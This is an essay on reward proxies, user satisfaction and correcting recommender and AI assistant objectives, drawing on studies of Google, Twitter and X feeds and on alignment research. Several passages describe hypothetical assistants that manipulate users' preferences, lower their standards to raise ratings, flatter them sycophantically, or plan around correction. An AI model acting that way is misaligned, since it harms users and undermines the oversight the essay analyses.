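They compared the two rewards on live traffic for more than a month. With the new reward, five-star ratings rose by 0.48 per cent and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89 per cent. Likes rose by 0.53 per cent, and users dismissed 3.03 per cent fewer items, although the network had not trained on likes or dismissals. The study's main measure was engagement that users found satisfying, which rose by 0.23 per cent, while unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 per cent. The ratings and dismissals are more convincing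 evidence, because a separate model predicted which engagement was satisfying.

The improvements are small, but the team changed only one of the components that propose items, and another system made the final selection. The result suggests that user reports can improve a reward based on behaviour even when very few people respond. But when the researchers multiplied by the predicted probability without the cut-off at 0.75, unsatisfying engagement fell and satisfying engagement did not rise significantly. The engineers were in effect the outer level, choosing the formula by trying several and comparing the results.

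Similar predictions may soon be common for AI products. For example, the 2026 paper *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* combines a user study with records and satisfaction scores from a commercial search engine to predict how people rate AI-written overviews of search results.

ShareChat, an Indian social media company, ranks content by a weighted average of signals such as clicks, shares and time spent. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's system for learning those weights automatically. The system resembles the outer level that Silver and Sutton propose, but it was scored on a company goal such as user retention or growth. Someone who kept returning out of habit would therefore count as a success whether or not she was glad she did.

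Retention also affects how companies use surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms discussed signals other than engagement. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Others did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention. There is no clear public evidence to check these reports against. If platforms keep mainly the survey signals that help retention, complaints about whatever keeps people coming back will have the least influence on the weights.

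The wording of a question also determines how useful the answer is to whoever has to fix the problem. In 2023, YouTube asked users whether that day's homepage had too many clickbait videos or too many videos with spoilers. The company can tell from the answers what to change, which it can't tell from a low star rating.

### Ranking by what people say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what would change in Twitter's feed if user reports had more weight. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that the engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether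 they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based ranking selected tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked its selection slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less (−0.18). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at time spent would not have noticed that users liked the political tweets less.

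Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's answers and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the tweets selected for engagement. Most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side became less common, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, apparently because it didn't bother users and so their answers didn't correct for it.

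This side effect may be easy to avoid. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. But someone had to decide that hostility mattered, because the users' answers would not have produced this rule. The side effect may also depend on the kind of group. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences, compared with ranking by engagement, reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

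The re-ranking was exploratory, and the pool of tweets was small. About half of it came from the engagement-based ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. The study also took only a single snapshot of each feed, so it couldn't show whether users would still have preferred their new feed after six months, or whether people would have started writing different tweets.

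More recent evidence suggests one way a complaint can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared the values each user professed, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

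One possible reason for the mismatch is that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less closely, and Democrats' replies tended to go slightly against their values. If someone replies to a post because she objects to it, the ranking may show her more posts like it, which she may also object to. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether this loop causes the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement included only 961 events from 149 people. They also found that the mismatch was worse than users realised, so many users may not have known they had anything to complain about.

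### What determines the speed of correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's speed limit applies to the whole interval between the start of the harm and the change in behaviour. It's useful to divide this interval into parts:

v(t_show + t_report + t_change) < r

Here v is how fast the system changes the world, and r is how much it can change the world before the current reward starts to do harm. The three times are how long the harm takes to show, how long it takes to collect enough reports, and how long it takes to change the weights and retrain. Shortening one of these times helps little if another is very long. Google's recommender learned from new interactions within 24 hours, but that speed would not help a user whose problem took a year to appear.

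The time needed to collect enough reports depends on the size of the harm as well as the response rate. Suppose that 10 per cent of ratings normally have one or two stars, and a change in the reward makes them 1.89 per cent less common, as in Google's test. To limit the chance of getting the direction of the change wrong to one in forty, a company needs about 190,000 answers from each of two groups. At a response rate of 2 per cent, it has to send each group nearly ten million surveys. If a bad reward doubled the share of low ratings instead, about 100 answers from each group would be enough, which would take 5,000 surveys per group. A slight harm to everyone could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, especially at a smaller company, although a large platform would notice an obvious failure quickly.

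More surveys do not help if the people who answer them are unrepresentative. Suppose half of all users are satisfied, and 3 per cent of satisfied users and 1 per cent of dissatisfied users respond. Three-quarters of the answers will then be positive, however many surveys are sent. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a separate paper by Google researchers, addresses this kind of problem. Christakopoulou's team found that most ratings were high, possibly because people prefer to rate things they enjoyed, and improved its predictions by giving low ratings three to five times as much weight. This correction works only if some dissatisfied users respond, and those who have already left the platform will not see the survey.

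The delay before harm becomes visible is harder to shorten. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update within four days because users could see the flattery in single answers and the company still had the previous version. An assistant that gradually reduced its user's contact with friends might take a year to make her unhappy, and even then she might not blame the assistant. Testing new weights on 1 per cent of users first limits how many people are exposed to such harm. But if the harm takes six months to appear, the trial also delays every real improvement by six months, which competing companies will be reluctant to accept.

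Correcting the weights does not always undo what the system has changed. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a ranking that has driven diversity down to 1 can bring it back up to 5 once diversity is in the proxy. On a real platform, people may have learned to write angrier posts in the meantime and followed accounts the ranking suggested. It isn't clear how long such effects last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months, although these experiments could not measure how ranking changes what people write. Other harms are permanent. If a fitness assistant puts too much weight on activity and its user ruins her knee, lowering that weight afterwards will protect only other users.

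Finally, the people who set the weights have to receive the complaint and want to act on it. Platforms funded by advertising have a reason to keep people online longer, and Milli and colleagues note that this may make them reluctant to give surveys more weight. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. In another study they cite, by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts further down the feed did not reduce how often people liked or shared posts. People who don't use the system, such as the targets of an angry post, get no survey. They can complain to a newspaper or a regulator, but that is much slower.

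### From recommenders to agents that plan

A recommender chooses among existing items. It cannot fill in the surveys or stop an engineer from changing its weights, so Google succeeded in a setting where the system could not interfere with correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot does not interfere either. It pursues each new proxy without anticipating the next, so it neither resists the change nor prepares for it. It also changes the attributes themselves, such as diversity, rather than only their measurements. An agent that could plan around correction, as Byrnes expects capable systems to do, would violate these assumptions, and neither the theorem nor the experiments would give much reassurance about it.

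The difficulties of correcting feeds are more likely to apply to agents than the successes are. Whatever kind of system a company runs, few people answer surveys, some harms take years to show, and the company cares about retention. Even an agent that did not resist correction would do harm until people found the error. It could probably do more harm in that time than a feed could, because a feed influences people only through what they choose to look at, while an agent might move their money or change their appointments.

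An agent that talks to its user has an advantage over a feed because it can ask her about a problem as soon as something seems wrong, instead of waiting for the 2 per cent of people who answer surveys. Her explanation might reveal an attribute that the reward left out. But these conversations would also let the agent influence her answers.

Developers could instead apply the speed limit directly, by restricting an agent between reports to actions that are small or easy to undo. They could allow larger actions only where earlier reports had shown the reward to be reliable. A fitness assistant might then increase a user's weekly exercise by no more than a tenth before asking how she felt. This would give her time to report a sore knee before it became a serious injury. The restriction would also rule out some of the bold long-term plans that Silver and Sutton hope agents will discover, unless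 those plans could be carried out in steps that each left time for correction.

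## User satisfaction as a proxy, and where the regress could end

In Silver and Sutton's scheme, step counts and sleep readings are proxies for the user's satisfaction. Her satisfaction is in turn a proxy for her actual welfare, or for what she would want if she thought it over. Anyone who doubts that satisfaction is an accurate proxy needs another measure to compare it with, and that measure will also be a proxy. Christakopoulou and colleagues add a step below satisfaction by treating survey answers as only a proxy for how satisfied users are.

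This regress raises one problem about knowledge and another about optimisation. The problem about knowledge is that nobody can prove the highest measure is right, because there is no higher measure to check it against. People routinely manage despite this. The makers of early thermometers had no perfect thermometer to consult, so they compared instruments that worked in different ways and looked for agreement.

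Goodhart's law applies to the highest measure too. An imperfect measure of satisfaction may do no harm until a system optimises it, and the harm then depends on how far the system optimises it.

### A part of health that nobody reports

Take again the user who divides her energy between activity, a, and sleep, s, and reports 0.6a + 0.8s. Now add the health of her joints, j, which also takes energy, because she has to warm up, stretch and rest. The limit becomes

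a² + s² + j² ≤ 100, with j ≥ 0

and her welfare is 0.6a + 0.8s + j. Her joints affect her welfare but not her reports, since cartilage has no nerves and can wear for years before anything hurts.

The assistant's reward covers only activity and sleep. As training proceeds and the outer level tunes the weights to her reports, energy moves away from her joints:

| Report | Activity | Sleep | Joint health | Welfare |
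|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 7.07 | 4.24 | 5.66 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.66 | 5.20 | 6.93 | 5.00 | 13.66 |
| 9.90 | 5.94 | 7.92 | 1.41 | 11.31 |
| 10.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

Her reports double from 5 to 10 while her welfare falls from 13.66 to 10. All the readings are accurate and all her reports are sincere. The assistant has not threatened her, flattered her or tampered with a sensor.

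Optimising her report improves her welfare at first. If her report is R, the most joint health she can have is √(100 − R²), so her welfare is at most R + √(100 − R²), which is highest when R is 7.07. After that, each equal increase in R lowers her welfare by more than the one before, as we would expect from the theorem on omitted attributes. Raising R from 9.9 to 10 lowers her welfare by 1.31, more than twice what she gained as R rose from 5 to 7.07. A developer who looked only at the reports would see steady improvement.

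### Why a satisfied user may not be well off

A scan could reveal the damage to her joints, but philosophers have argued that satisfaction and welfare can also differ for reasons that no scan would detect.

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He thought we would refuse to plug in for life, so something must matter to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He also thought we would refuse a machine that turned us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, because we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

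The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* includes status quo bias among the replies to Nozick. People may refuse the machine because they prefer the life they already have. If so, someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along might choose to stay. But Nozick's point can be made without the machine. A language tutor could surround a student with conversation partners who pretend to understand her Spanish. She would feel fluent and report a good month, just as she would if she were fluent.

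Satisfaction also depends on what a person will accept. The philosopher Dan Haybron remarks that nobody says they just want their children to be satisfied with their lives, because a life only has to be good enough to be satisfactory. He imagines a country whose people are all disabled and mildly depressed but like to count their blessings. They might reasonably report high satisfaction, yet few of us would call them happy. Haybron still thinks satisfaction ratings are useful, because they may show whose lives are going better by their own standards. But an assistant could raise its user's ratings by lowering the user's standards, for instance by talking every evening about people who are worse off.

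Hardship can lower them too. Jon Elster and Amartya Sen wrote in the 1980s about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, this is a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women have to put up with. She came to see it as a violation of her rights only later, and she now helps other women report abuse to the police. Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

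During those years, Vasanti might have given her marriage a passable rating because it was roughly what she expected. She would probably have revealed more if asked about pain. Adaptation may therefore distort people's overall ratings more than their reports of particular harms, which is a reason to ask about both.

How much these cases matter depends on what welfare is. Hedonists think it is pleasant experience, desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, and others think it includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not one wants them. A hedonist would trust the minute-by-minute dial readings in the cold-water experiment over the students' later choices, and would see no loss of welfare in the experience machine. A desire theorist would ask whether the student wanted to speak Spanish or only to feel that she could. Developers take a position on what welfare is,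 even if unintentionally, when they decide what to ask users.

### Preferences that the assistant changes

An assistant can change what its user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. It would end up supporting her routine fast food, and she would be truly satisfied with it, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

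Carroll and colleagues write θₜ for everything about a person at time t that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions. To score a month with Alice, a designer has to decide which θ does the scoring. It could be her present self at each moment, her self at the start or her self at the end:

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ), Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀) or Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H)

In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He values being shown them at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If each showing is scored by his values at the time, the total becomes positive at the third showing. If every showing is scored by his final values, one is enough, because the converted Bob approves of it in retrospect.

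Scoring by his initial self would protect him only if he wasn't already a conspiracy theorist. If he was, the system would keep him one, and would persuade him again if he changed his mind. People's initial wishes can also be a poor guide to how they will feel later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that scored by his initial wish would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

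The outcome report in the two-level scheme is closest to scoring by the final self. Silver and Sutton value such reports because they come after the consequences, but by then the assistant may have changed the user, in which case it is the changed user who judges the month. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF has a similar fault, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

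They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and find that each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious rules lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction, which in Bob's case means the system never acts.

Mathematics alone cannot settle which influences are legitimate. If Bob dreaded piano lessons and later came to love them, the numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy theory example, but most people would think the influence was good for him. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes are changing, and do so acceptably, without a theory of which wishes should take priority.

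### Making satisfaction the goal

The simplest way to end the regress is to say that satisfaction is itself what matters, rather than a proxy for something else. Silver and Sutton call user feedback the "top-level goal" of the optimisation, but they don't claim that it is the same as welfare. That claim requires assuming that the user is the final authority on how well her life is going. This assumption is appealing because no expert could then overrule her.

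Plant argues in *Life Satisfaction and Its Discontents* that this view is a kind of desire theory, in which only people's desires about their lives as a whole count. He objects that it makes welfare depend too much on opinion. Suppose that yesterday you thought all that mattered was having studied some philosophy, which you have done, and today you think all that matters is being King of England. On this view your life has gone from perfect to terrible, though only your opinion has changed. The view also implies that nothing can make a small child's life better or worse, because small children can't evaluate their lives as a whole.

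This objection matters in practice when an assistant can talk to its user all day. Persuading her to expect less would count as a real improvement in her life, and would often take little effort. Her worn joints would not count as a loss until they bothered her.

A defender could count only satisfaction that is informed and free from manipulation, as the philosopher L. W. Sumner does. On his account, someone who is content only because she doesn't know her partner is unfaithful is not doing well. This fits most people's intuitions, but it brings the regress back, because a rating of 9 doesn't show whether the user knew enough or formed her view freely. Somebody has to judge which facts she needed and which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation, so the rating is again only evidence.

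### What the user would want if she knew more

Another way to end the regress is to aim for what the user would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had time to think. This works well for the joints in the example, because the user would presumably give up some activity and sleep for healthier joints if a physiotherapist explained what her training was doing to them.

A limited version is easy to put into practice. The assistant could show her a scan before she filled in her monthly report, or ask her again a week after she had read about the risks. Either would probably improve her reports, though she still wouldn't be fully informed.

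To end the regress, though, the approach has to assume that there is one thing the user would want under ideal conditions and that somebody can find out what it is. Nobody can observe the fully informed user, so a developer has to estimate her wishes with a model, which is another proxy that a strong optimiser could exploit. The estimate may also depend on which facts she hears first, who explains them and how long she deliberates. Choosing these conditions takes judgement, and the choice could determine the answer.

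Carroll and colleagues call this approach privileged reward, one of their eight rules. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal to build a machine that does what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. They don't object to the rule if the designer picks the right reward function, but picking one means deciding between values. Even the right one could lead a system to change users in ways they later consider to be for the worse, as happened to Derek.

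Some philosophers also doubt that fulfilling a person's informed wishes is always good for that person. John Rawls imagined a man who knows all the facts and wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. If you think his life would go badly even if he got his wish, you don't believe that informed preferences alone determine what is good for someone.

### Several imperfect measures

Developers could combine several measures whose faults differ, instead of looking for one that is beyond doubt. Economists have tried this for whole countries. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) collected 136 aspects of well-being from major works of philosophy, psychology and economics. They then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options that differed in how they rated on a few of these aspects. Varying the aspects at random let them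 estimate how much each one contributed to people's choices.

These estimates serve as weights. If wₖ is the level of aspect k and u is a person's utility, then a small change in her well-being is approximately

Δu ≈ Σₖ (∂u/∂wₖ) Δwₖ

Happiness, health and life satisfaction had some of the largest weights. Several aspects that surveys measure less often mattered at least as much, including the well-being of one's family, security, having choices, and living a moral and meaningful life. An assistant tuned only to satisfaction would neglect these unless they affected its user's satisfaction.

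The method assumes that what people say they would choose is an unbiased measure of what they prefer. Benjamin and colleagues call this "surely wrong", partly because people favour answers that make them look good, but they still prefer the method to letting experts choose the weights. They add that hypothetical choices may reveal what people want on reflection, without prejudices such as racism, and may be a better guide to welfare than people's actual choices.

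Optimising the index raises a further difficulty, because the weights describe a person's current situation and so are accurate only for small changes. Suppose someone has five free hours a day and spends one with her family, f, and four on her hobbies, h, and her welfare is √f + √h. Her welfare is now 3, and the weights are 0.5 for family and 0.25 for hobbies. Moving half an hour from hobbies to family raises her welfare to 3.10. A system that maximised the index with those weights would give all five hours to her family, which would raise the index from 1.5 to 2.5 but reduce her welfare to 2.24. For large changes, Benjamin and colleagues claim only that the index can rank some outcomes and not others.

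Updating the weights as the user's life changes would help, as it does with any proxy, and so would choosing measures that fail for different reasons. Adding one scan would help protect the user's joints, whereas five more questions about satisfaction would not. The weight on the scan doesn't have to be exact. If the reward gave joint health only half the correct weight, her welfare would settle at 13.42, which recovers more than four-fifths of what she lost. A quarter of the correct weight would recover about half.

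But the outer level would cut this weight, just as it would cut the weight on blood pressure, unless somebody outside the scheme protected it. Benjamin and colleagues' index also depends on outside judgement, since the researchers chose which aspects to list and what kind of question to ask. When respondents voted on national policies instead of choosing for themselves, political rights and compassion for the poor also received high weights.

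### Limiting the optimisation

The example with the joints also suggests a way to tolerate a wrong measure. If the assistant had stopped when the user's reports reached 8.66, she would have been no worse off than at the start. Abram Demski describes one general method in *Learning Normativity*, an essay on how machines might learn what people consider correct. A system called a quantilizer takes a set of actions that people believe are reasonably safe, ranks them by some measure, and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

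Suppose the fitness assistant draws its plans from those that experienced coaches have given to similar clients, and picks from the tenth that it expects to earn the best reports. If c is the fraction of coaches' plans that would be disastrous and q is the fraction it picks from, then

P(disaster) ≤ c/q

even if all the disastrous plans are in the top group. With one disaster in 10,000 plans and q equal to a tenth, the risk is at most one in 1,000. Plans that wear out a client's joints completely should be rare in the collection, because coaches know about joints. Their knowledge protects the user although her reports contain none of it.

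This shifts the need for judgement to choosing a safe collection and an acceptable risk. It also gives up most strategies that no coach would have tried. The protection could erode over time, because a mild optimiser that repeatedly starts from its own earlier choices becomes a strong one. If next month's collection consists of the plans that did best this month, the limit of one in 1,000 becomes one in 100, and a month later one in ten.

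Developers could instead limit how far ahead the system plans, which Carroll and colleagues show prevents some kinds of influence but not others. In a simple model with two possible sets of preferences, they prove that if influencing a person leads to a higher average reward in the long run, a system with a long enough planning horizon will always do it. A short horizon removes that incentive. But a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

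### Feedback at every level

Demski's main proposal is to stop looking for a final level. He starts from how children learn a language. The speech they hear contains mistakes, the grammar rules they learn at school have exceptions, and their teachers are sometimes wrong. None of these sources is the standard of correct English, yet nearly everyone learns it, and some people write better than their teachers.

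When designers can't write down what people value, they can have the machine learn it. They then have to specify how it should learn, and if they can't, they can have it learn that too. Demski thinks each step up helps but leaves a new specification problem. He would therefore accept feedback at every level and combine the levels in one learner, so that what it learns about one level applies to the others.

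Suppose the user sees a scan of her joints. The ordinary two-level scheme lets her give the assistant a low rating for the month. Demski's scheme would also let her tell it that her earlier ratings were too high because she didn't notice slow damage. The assistant could then reinterpret those ratings, and might become more careful about her hearing and teeth before she mentioned them. It could also learn that a user's ratings are less reliable just before lunch.

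People could also correct the system's reasoning. Demski points out that the most accurate way to predict feedback may be to assume that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates, in which case manipulating people would not be wrong. Low ratings alone would not remove this assumption, because it predicts those ratings so well. Someone who could inspect the system's reasoning could reject the assumption directly, though that would require much better tools for understanding such systems.

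This seems the most promising answer to the problem about knowledge, because people only have to notice errors and be able to correct them, not prove that any measure is right. But it assumes that the system starts out interpreting feedback well enough to understand their corrections.

Demski also proposed a design for how such a learner might work, in which quantilizers choose the measure, the safe collection and the strictness that other quantilizers use, through as many levels as one likes. He concedes that the design has two serious faults. The system can't reinterpret feedback it has already absorbed. The whole hierarchy also grows out of an initial set of candidates with no level above it. Harmful candidates in that set could choose harmless-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, so later feedback against the original candidates would have no effect.

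If developers built a fitness assistant this way, they would still have to choose its starting point, and people would have to be able to replace that starting point if the developers chose badly. Those people would have no perfect measure of the user's welfare either. But they could compare her reports with scans, ask her what she thinks of the results, and argue with one another about what they had missed, as long as the assistant had not already influenced them all.
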